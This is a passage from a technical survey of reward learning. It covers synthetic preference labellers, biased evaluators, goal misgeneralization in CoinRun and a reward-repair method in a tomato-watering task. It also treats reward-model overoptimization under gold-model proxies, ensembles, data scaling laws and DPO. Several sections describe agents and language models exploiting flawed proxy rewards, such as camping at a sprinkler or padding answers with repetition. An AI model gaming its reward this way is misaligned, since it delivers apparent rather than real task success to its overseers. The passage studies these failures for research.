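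Lee and colleagues compared two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. The first, PrefPPO, is an updated version of the 2017 method. The second, PEBBLE, lets the agent explore before it sees any labels, and rescores all its past experience whenever the reward estimate changes. PEBBLE did better in most environments, especially with the robot arm, and Lee and colleagues do not identify any kind of error that put PrefPPO ahead. The errors affected how well each method worked more than which method did better. Both did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal labellers, and often did badly with the two that give wrong answers at random. On the hardest task, a four-legged walker, ties and skipped pairs were more useful than the oracle's perfect labels.

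The learner's assumptions probably explain the damage from random mistakes. The mistake labeller is right 90% of the time whether the two clips are nearly equal or far apart. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a rate of 90% means a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. If A beats B by 2.2 and B beats C by 2.2, then A beats C by 4.4, which implies a rate of 99%. But the labeller also prefers A to C only 90% of the time, so no set of scores fits all three rates. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, whereas Lee and colleagues deliberately gave their learners no information about the type of error.

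The benchmark also helped settle which pairs to send to the labeller. On the four-legged walker, choosing the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain worked better than choosing at random, even though the labeller labelled more of those pairs as ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible did not help. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from noisy preferences, uses the same scripted labellers.

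Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, but not a bias that most labellers share. In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) gave agents feedback from a group of evaluators, 80% of whom were biased in the same direction. The evaluators report a number for each action instead of comparing clips. In one test, an agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 20 points and must avoid lava, which costs 50. A "candy" square is worth −0.1, but the biased evaluators score it at 10 and score lava at −1. The mean report for candy is about 8 and the median is 10, and agents that used either one went for the candy.

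Ghasemi and Crowley occasionally audit the evaluators against a fact that the agent can check, such as the true penalty for lava. Each audit multiplies an evaluator's weight by e^(−η × the size of its error), where η sets how fast the weights adjust. At η = 0.5, one audit on lava would cut a biased evaluator's weight to about one part in 40 billion. The agent then follows the honest minority. The method also worked on a hopping robot task in which biased evaluators penalized forward speed. In a simpler choice among ten options, a standard technique that estimates each evaluator's reliability from its agreement with the others did best when 20% were biased, but its performance collapsed once a majority were biased. The audit method also failed when there were no honest evaluators.

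These results depend on the audit covering a topic that the biased evaluators misjudge. In the grid, the audit catches the evaluators who overrate candy because they also understate the danger of lava. An evaluator who was honest about lava but wrong about candy would keep full weight. The experimenters also wrote the audit rule by hand from the planted reward, which in effect gives the agent a small part of the answer.

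### Correct feedback, wrong lesson

Learning can also go wrong when the feedback is accurate. For example, a robot might learn to feed a patient from training clips in which the good attempts happen to be the slow ones. A reward for slowness would fit the labels as well as a reward for getting food to the patient's mouth, but a robot that maximizes slowness may hardly move. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* studied this kind of failure on three benchmark tasks, including a feeding task. The learned rewards failed to capture what had caused the preferences, and agents trained on them behaved badly. One practical lesson was that designers must consider what to leave out of the reward model's input as well as what to include, since any extra feature may happen to match the labels.

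An agent can make the same error even when it trains directly on the planted reward. In the video game CoinRun, the character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and gets 10 points for reaching a coin, which is normally at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same points on every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats this as closely related to the feeding robot's problem.

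The planted score alone can hide an agent's failure to pursue the target. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels did not seek out the coin but still got it in 59.13% of the changed levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Experimenters can confirm the cause by removing it. When they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels, the failure became rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that a little variety was enough, since agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. This is easy to fix if the designer already knows that position is the confusing feature, but in a richer task nobody may have thought of the feature that needs to vary.

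### The tomato that was always worth another visit

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used a version of the tomato task to compare learning a reward from scratch with correcting a faulty one. Their version replaces the bucket with a sprinkler. The planted reward gives reward for each tomato only on the first visit, so the best agent visits them all. The faulty reward treats the tomatoes correctly but also rewards standing at the sprinkler, and an agent trained on it goes there and stays.

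The first approach is the 2017 method with some updates. It compares whole episodes of 100 steps, and the synthetic labeller follows the Bradley-Terry rule. After about 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward was positive for every visit to any tomato square, so the agent picked one tomato and stayed there.

A simplified example shows how such a reward can fit the labels. Suppose the planted reward gives 1 point per tomato and the learned one gives 1 point per visit.

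| Episode | Planted reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tour of two tomatoes | 2 | 2 |
| Tour of five tomatoes | 5 | 5 |
| 90 steps on one tomato | 1 | 90 |

Under both rewards, the labeller should prefer the longer of the two tours 95% of the time. If the data consist of tours like these, the learned reward fits them perfectly, and more labels of the same kind won't reveal its error. It is wrong about episodes like the one in the last row, which hardly occur until an agent starts to maximize the learned reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this as mistaking a means for an end. Visiting a tomato square is how one waters the tomato, but a second visit has no value.

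Enough labelled comparisons between tours and long stays would have ruled out this reward, and the next round of labelling does include the long stays. But the method then fits a new reward, which may be wrong about something else the data do not cover. Performance in this task rose and fell from round to round instead of settling. A designer without the planted reward to check against would not know in which round to stop.

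The repair method, called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the faulty reward and learns a correction g to add to it. It also needs a reference policy, which is some existing way of acting that need not be good. The one in the tomato task visits only three tomatoes. Each round goes as follows:

1. Train an agent on the faulty reward plus the current correction.
2. Run this agent and the reference policy 19 times each.
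3. Ask the labeller to compare every run of one with every run of the other, which gives 361 labels.
4. Fit a new correction to all the labels so far.

The fitting step minimizes

preference loss + λ₁ × (average of g² over both episodes, in pairs that the faulty reward ranks correctly) + λ₂ × (average of g² over the preferred episode, in pairs that it ranks wrongly).

Here g is the total correction over an episode, and the preference loss is the usual measure of how badly the rewards predict the labels. The λ₁ term discourages changes where the faulty reward already agrees with the labeller. Where the faulty reward gets a pair wrong, the correction can fix it by raising the preferred episode's reward or lowering the other's, and the λ₂ term penalizes only raising.

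Suppose the sprinkler gives 1 point per step. An episode there earns 90 points under the faulty reward, while the reference policy's three tomatoes earn 3, and the labeller prefers the tomatoes. Raising the tour's reward by 90 points would reverse the ranking but add a penalty of 90², or 8,100, times λ₂, whereas lowering the sprinkler's reward by 90 adds no penalty under that term. The correction therefore removes the sprinkler's reward and leaves the tomato rewards unchanged. Those rewards already stop after the first visit, and an agent that follows them tours the whole grid. PBRR doesn't need to learn from comparisons that a second visit is worth nothing, which is the step where learning a reward from scratch failed.

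Both the special loss and the choice of pairs matter. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the ordinary preference loss alone, it raised the value of whatever the reference policy did, and the agent stuck to those three tomatoes without exploring further. A rival repair method, which compares only the current agent's own runs with one another, similarly learned to value the three tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler and never found the ones in the upper half of the grid.

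The other test environments were a pandemic simulator, an insulin simulator and a motorway junction. Over nine random seeds, PBRR significantly outperformed every other method in at least one round in all the environments except the motorway, and no other method significantly outperformed it in any environment. A randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well as the chosen ones.

The tomato task suits PBRR because the faulty reward is wrong about only one square. To test how much this matters, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the faulty reward also penalize three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR still came close to the best possible score but needed more labels. When they started from a random neural network instead, PBRR failed, and they recommend learning a reward from scratch in that case. PBRR can also stop too early. Once the agent beats the reference policy and the reward ranks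 the two correctly, little prompts further repair, even if a better policy exists. In the insulin task, training an agent on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the agent worse, a small case of the overoptimization that researchers have measured in language models.

### Helping to build a house nobody has described

All of these tasks keep one planted reward for the whole experiment, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) changes the target between episodes. A simulated person in the game Minecraft has a plan for a building, and an assistant that can't see the plan has to help. The assistant gets no labels and must infer the goal from what the person builds. The score is easy to compute because it is how much closer the structure gets to the plan.

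There are about 10^400 possible building plans, while most earlier studies of this kind had only a few possible rewards. If all the plans were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,330 bits, or at least that many yes-or-no comparisons. But the assistant can be useful without knowing the whole plan, because a few blocks of a wall suggest where the next ones go. On buildings that were not in its training data, it completed 27.0% of the goal itself while the simulated person took 158 actions, and it did better than a carefully tuned standard algorithm. The simulated person was a network trained by imitation, and it stayed fixed while the experimenters compared assistants. A real builder might change the plan or wait to see what the assistant does.

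### Cheap repetition, simple goals

The main advantage of a written reward is that it allows many controlled comparisons. *B-Pref* crosses four tasks with six labellers and two methods and repeats each combination ten times, for a total of 480 training runs. The people who labelled clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per answer. At 2,000 labels per run, the number used in one of the walker experiments, 480 runs would take about 1,000 hours of human labelling. Experimenters also could not make a human labeller short-sighted by a factor of exactly 0.9 without changing anything else. When they move the coin or remove one term of a loss and the behaviour changes, they can be confident about the cause.

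These environments can only test goals that somebody can write down. The planted rewards in the 2017 robot tasks are simple functions of distances, positions and speeds. Lee and colleagues chose tasks with frequent rewards, in which the learner receives the robot's joint positions directly and doesn't have to interpret images. Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, in less than an hour. They had no written reward for a backflip, so they could only show videos of the result.

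Synthetic labellers also compare short clips by adding up the reward within each one, which people may not do. This total leaves out whether the agent ends the clip in a good position or a hopeless one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared whole episodes partly for this reason, citing evidence that such totals predict human choices poorly. A better model would measure how far each action falls short of the best one available, but that required too much computation in their more realistic simulators.

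Experimenters may also adjust the target to suit the labeller. The standard robot tasks penalize large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a video can't see torque. A program could have measured it, so if the penalty had stayed, the synthetic labels would have carried information that no human viewer had.

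## Language models trained against a stand-in for human judgment

Researchers can use the score of a large reward model trained on human preferences as the planted target when nobody can write down the goal itself, such as helpfulness. The score depends on wording and content in ways that no short formula could capture. Researchers have used this design mainly to study overoptimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the score on the planted target falls.

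### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues introduced the design in 2022. Their gold reward model has 6 billion parameters and came from the work on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained with RLHF. It had learned from human preferences, but in the experiment its own scores define what is right. The steps are:

1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters writes pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
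2. The gold model scores both answers, and a program marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. This yields 100,000 comparisons.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learn from 90,000 of the comparisons. The other 10,000 show how well the proxies predict new labels.
4. Best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning optimizes the language model's answers against one of the proxies.
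5. The gold model scores the resulting answers.

The reinforcement learning algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the model in small steps and was then the standard choice for RLHF. Step 4 does not use the gold model, so any gap between the two scores at the end comes from what the proxy failed to learn.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge to the pothole, but the gold model is right by definition in this experiment. Results for single prompts are erratic, and a clear pattern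 appears only in the average over many prompts.

### The curve of the true score

On average, the gold score first rises with the proxy score and later falls. Gao and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They describe the curves with d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If the starting model's average score is zero, the gold score is

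- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

The curve for best-of-n is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). The following table uses the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2 and the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence.

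| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values the true score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, so a developer who samples a few dozen would not see it decline. Choosing among 16 already gives 79% of the peak score. Past the peak, the score falls slowly because doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats, and it would not return to zero until n reached about 200 billion.

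Gao and colleagues chose the parabola after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to 60,000 answers, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. For reinforcement learning, they chose the logarithmic form after other forms fitted or extrapolated worse. That form can't be right for very small changes to the model, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

The coefficients of the two curves are not comparable. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a = 1 and b = 0.2 would put its peak at d = 55, or a KL divergence of about 3,000 nats. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Best-of-n only selects among the starting model's answers, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score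 against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Part of the difference is inefficiency. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest gain that any method can get from a given KL divergence when it optimizes the true reward. In a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and two other training methods stayed well below it. The usual formula for best-of-n can also overstate the divergence, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as an upper bound. If a model always gives the same answer, choosing among 16 copies leaves the divergence at zero, but the formula gives 1.84 nats.

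Other researchers have found the same rise and fall with different models and rewards. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced it with publicly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, though with best-of-n they struggled to see it until they made a quarter of the labels wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. In its medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. Methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model can overoptimize too.

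### Why a better proxy score can mean a worse answer

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to produce a decline. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. An answer whose proxy score is x above average then has an expected gold score of

x × (variance of gold scores) / (variance of gold scores + variance of noise)

above average. If the two variances are equal, an answer 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1 point above average on the gold score. The proxy promises twice what it delivers, but a higher proxy score is still better news.

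Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are usually better among the labelled pairs, a proxy can learn that longer is always better, and optimization will then produce answers far longer than any that a labeller compared. In one such example from Coste and colleagues, a model trained with PPO against a single reward model was asked for the airport nearest to Seattle. It named the right one and then kept repeating that it was "a major hub" until the text broke off.

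A proxy reward's errors matter most when they affect the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) built proxies from a gold reward by reversing its ranking among either only the best answers or only the worst. With the best answers reversed, performance could look acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew. Ranking the best answers correctly was enough to guide training well. This makes sense because the harder a method optimizes, the more of its output consists of answers the proxy ranks highest.

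A proxy can also be wrong without producing this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline first and then improve. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some errors in the proxy make the true reward rise faster than it would if the model were trained on the true reward directly. The rise and fall is therefore an experimental finding about reward models that learn from a limited set of comparisons, and does not follow from imperfection alone.

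### Larger proxies, more labels and a price on drift

Gao and colleagues varied one part of the design at a time. With the language model and the 90,000 labels fixed, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. Each tenfold increase in size therefore bought about the same reduction. For best-of-n, a also changed smoothly with size, while for reinforcement learning a single value of a fitted all the proxies. These trends let the researchers predict the highest gold score that a proxy of a given size would allow. (The label on their plot of these predictions gives the maximum score as a/2b, but that is the distance at which it occurs.)

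More labels also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though the coefficients followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Going over the same labels repeatedly did not help:

| Training data | Error in predicting new labels |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, seen four times | 0.684 |
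| 8,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.655 |

The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the proxy gives to the correct label, and guessing gives an error of log 2, or 0.693. Contrary to what Gao and colleagues expected, larger models didn't need substantially fewer labels to get past the threshold. Other results inside OpenAI contradicted this finding, so it may be peculiar to the set-up.

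A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers. The gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, even though a larger model might be expected to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner. Because the comparison covers only two sizes, it is weak evidence about much larger models.

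A penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score that reinforcement learning reached at a given divergence but, surprisingly, not the gold score. Runs with a penalty moved along the same gold curve as runs without one and stopped earlier on it, so ending training sooner would have had the same benefit. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, but warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

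Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the value of collecting fresh labels during training. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each round, the gold score should rise by b × d × log k. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

### Several reward models instead of one

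If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one model's mistakes should score lower on the others. Coste and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models. The members of each ensemble were trained on the same labels and differed only in the random initialization of their scoring layer and the random order of their training data. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences.

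They combined the five scores in three ways. The first takes the mean. The second, worst-case optimization, takes the lowest score. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. In this invented example, the second answer exploits a flaw in one member:

| Scores from the five members | Mean | Lowest score | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
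| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 6 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

The mean favours the bad answer, while both cautious rules reject it.

Human annotators often disagree, so Coste and colleagues ran the experiment once with correct labels and once with 25% of them reversed. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The cautious rules showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The improvement looks smaller in a prompt-by-prompt comparison. With noisy labels and proxies of 44 million parameters, the answers chosen by ensembles beat those chosen by a single reward model about 58% of the time.

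With PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 in the noisy case, which considerably limited performance. An ensemble of four or five models was enough, and larger proxies or more data added to the ensemble's improvement.

Picking the most accurate of the five reward models would not have prevented overoptimization. The one with the highest error on held-out labels did not overoptimize, while others with lower errors did. A better gold score also did not guarantee a true answer. When asked about Seattle, the model trained with uncertainty weighting and PPO avoided the endless repetition but put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 13 miles south.

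Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with labels from people. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, which gave 25 for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about outputs that had been optimized against one of them, especially if they were built from different language models.

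Ensembles of reward models worked best when their members came from different starting models. In a summarization task with best-of-n, a larger reward model scored the summaries these ensembles chose higher than the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a starting model and 85.3% for single reward models. But reinforcement learning still exploited flaws that all the members shared. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers were lists, and in the summarization task its summaries doubled in length.

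Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove why adding reward models to an ensemble can't remove a bias they share. If the reward models' errors are independent and average to zero, a model optimized against their mean approaches the gold score it would have reached by optimizing the gold reward itself. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of reward models. If the reward models share a bias, the optimized model instead approaches the best behaviour under the biased reward. For example, the mean of 100 reward models that all score lists too highly also scores lists too highly.

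### How little 500 times more data buys

More or better labels might remove errors that an ensemble leaves in place. Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the language model may move at most K nats from its starting point, then

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

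The gain is the increase in average gold score over the starting model, and σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores. The fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt is p. It represents how well labels from one prompt carry over to another. Up to constants, the gain grows no faster than the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller.

The proof imagines a long list of possible answers whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. A prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant, and the method has to choose one. The limit from the data follows in four steps:

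1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
2. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of the best of N draws, where N is about 2pM.
3. For any positive number t, e^(t × best draw) is at most the sum of e^(t × draw) over all N draws. The average of that sum is N × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the best draw is on average at most (log N)/t + tσ²/2.
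4. This expression is smallest when t = √(2 log N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log N).

The exact formula has 1 + 2pM in place of N because the method can always fall back on an average answer. For the KL budget, a standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. This is the expression in step 3 with K in place of log N, so the same choice of t gives σ√(2K). The two limits are similar because choosing the best of n answers uses about log n nats, so a KL budget limits how many answers a method can effectively choose among, just as the labels limit how many it has information about.

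Aouad and colleagues also show that a method can come close to the bound. It can use its M comparisons on every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their complete order, and then choose the highest-ranked relevant one. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for large M and K the gain is smaller than the bound by a factor of at most √2. The same law holds for labels with Bradley-Terry noise, though it may take more labels to see it.

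In the experiment, the number of comparisons, M, rose 500-fold from 600 to 300,000, while √(log M) rose 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. More data helps more when labels carry over poorly between prompts. With p = 0.01, the bound itself rises by 84% over the same range, because only about a dozen of the answers in the smallest dataset are relevant to any one prompt.

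Aouad and colleagues trained ten reward models of 0.6 billion parameters on datasets of increasing size. For each, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. They then fitted four curves to the ten results:

| Assumed growth of the peak gain | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| In proportion to √(log M) | 0.992 |
| In proportion to log M | 0.990 |
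| In proportion to √M | 0.803 |
| In proportion to M | 0.571 |

The fits clearly rule out growth as fast as √M, but they hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted these small proxies slightly better. √(log M) fitted the larger proxies, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, better when the labels were correct. Each fit also includes a constant that shifts the whole curve up or down, so the good fit supports the shape of the law but not the figure of 40%. The shape held even though real gold scores were not normally distributed but skewed towards low values on the four prompts that the researchers examined.

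The theory explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score from the available labels. The average gold score of the chosen answers then equals their average proxy score, so optimizing harder never lowers the average gold score. But a trained network can be badly wrong about answers unlike any in its training data.

The law is also a rough guide to how far to optimize. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes labels and a larger one risks overoptimization. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the limit in the bound is 13.3 nats, but the procedure that comes close to the bound needs only about 6.7. In best-of-n, these values correspond to sampling 1.6 million and 2,100 answers. Nobody knows the value of p for a real dataset. The experiments only selected or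 reweighted answers from a fixed model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual training to future work.

### When the gold model resembles the proxy

In this design, the gold model is a neural network similar to the proxy. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, both were GPT-3 models with an added output for the score. A somewhat smaller network could therefore probably learn most of what the gold model had learned, but it may not be able to learn human judgment as fully. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real use. They also point out that a gold model leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels people give and what they want.

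If the gold model and the proxy share blind spots, the test will understate overoptimization. For example, if both overrate confident answers, optimization will make the answers more confident and both scores will rise, so the change will look like an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of such an effect when they compared two evaluators: a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and PaLM 2, which had not seen that data and was prompted to pick the better answer. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization after reinforcement learning. Shared blind spots may also help explain why ensembles did so well in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, where a gold model provided both the labels and the final scores.

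Using a gold model from a different family than the proxies may reduce the problem. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model built on Llama and proxies built on Qwen3, which are language models from different companies. Both are still networks trained on large amounts of text, so they probably still share some errors.

Resemblance can also distort a comparison between two kinds of proxy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit. It then trained smaller judges on the gold judge's verdicts and used them to train language models to write stories. Some of the smaller judges gave their verdict directly, and others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven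 of eight comparisons, the models trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

This result is a reason not to choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test. In the same study, a reasoning judge trained better models when it agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time than after further training had raised its agreement to 82.3%. But the comparison between direct and reasoning judges may not be fair. The gold judge also gives its verdict directly, and all the models belong to the Qwen3 family, so the direct judges may have passed on preferences that they share with it. Highly rated writing also wasn't always varied. In one of the winning set-ups, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

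Raychev and colleagues asked another judge, also a Qwen3 model, to compare the best stories from two of the eight set-ups. On the usual scale for such ratings, the gold judge's ratings imply it would prefer the direct judges' stories about 69% of the time in one set-up and 82% in the other. The new judge preferred them in 17 of 40 and 25 of 40 comparisons, respectively, or 52.5% overall, which is too close to an even split to confirm the advantage.

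## Comparing preference-optimization methods under one known reward

The gold-model experiments mostly kept the training method fixed and varied the proxy. Researchers can instead compare several training methods by giving them labels from the same planted reward and scoring the resulting models with that reward. A method can often gain reward by moving further from the starting model, so a fair comparison uses the true reward each method reaches at the same KL divergence from that model.

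### The film-review test

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO) with a comparison of this kind. A language model, GPT-2-large, had to continue the opening of an IMDb film review in a positive tone. The planted reward was a sentiment classifier, a network that estimates how likely a text is to be positive. The classifier compared pairs of continuations and always labelled the more positive one as preferred.

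DPO starts from the usual RLHF objective, with β as the price of drift from the starting model π₀. The model that maximizes it gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

The reward is therefore readable from the model's own probabilities, apart from the term with Z. That term is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry rule uses only differences between rewards, so it cancels. If w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

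−log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, with the log ratios in place of its scores. DPO needs no separate reward model because the language model does both jobs.

If three answers have planted scores of 2, 1 and 0, the starting model gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1, then the best model gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Dividing each of these probabilities by one third and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, which are the planted scores, each minus 1.31.

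Rafailov and colleagues carried out 22 training runs with different settings and measured the true reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating both PPO with a learned reward model and PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores, which were the true reward. The second comparison is more informative because it rules out a faulty reward model as the reason PPO did worse, so the cause must be how well PPO optimized the reward.

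### The same rise and fall without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate proxy score to exploit. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same log ratios but stop rewarding a wider gap between the two answers once it reaches a set margin. With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty on drift often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined almost at once, and IPO was the least prone to overoptimization.

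This experiment had no planted target. It measured quality by how often GPT-4, which had not produced the training labels, preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a parabola in the square root of the KL divergence, so the fit is no reason to prefer either formula.

This probably happens because the loss constrains only the gap between two answers. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers each start with a probability of 0.010. Training could lower the first to 0.008 and the second to 0.001. The loss would improve, but the 0.011 of probability they lost must move to other answers, which may include ones that no labeller compared. In a small artificial task with a single labelled pair of sequences, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside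 the data.

### Fresh samples against a fixed dataset

DPO usually trains offline, on a fixed dataset. In online training, the model keeps writing new pairs of answers and learns from labels on those. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters, which labelled four public datasets on summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline method trained directly on those labels. The online method used a smaller proxy model, trained on the same labels, to judge the new pairs. Both methods used the IPO loss, and the gold model scored the results.

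Both curves rose and fell, but online training generally did better at a given KL divergence and had the higher peak on all four datasets. Tuning does not explain this, because Tang and colleagues pooled many settings for the offline method and used just one for the online method. Nor did the online method have more information about the gold model, since its proxy had learned from the same labels. They tested five other explanations:

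- **Coverage.** Online training sees a wider range of answers. Tang and colleagues saved everything that an online run had generated, shuffled it, and trained offline on it. This helped little except on the chat dataset.
- **Quality of the data.** They built an offline dataset from the answers of a finished online model, which were very good. Training on it barely improved the starting model.
- **Accuracy.** The proxy judged pairs more accurately than an offline model did when its log ratios served as scores. But offline models that judged pairs better did not write better answers. Online models wrote the best answers and judged pairs in the original dataset no better than chance.
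- **The loss.** With a simpler method that only imitates the preferred answer, the gap remained on most of the datasets. In this case, though, shuffled online data did about as well as online training.
- **Size.** Larger models narrowed the gap only slowly.

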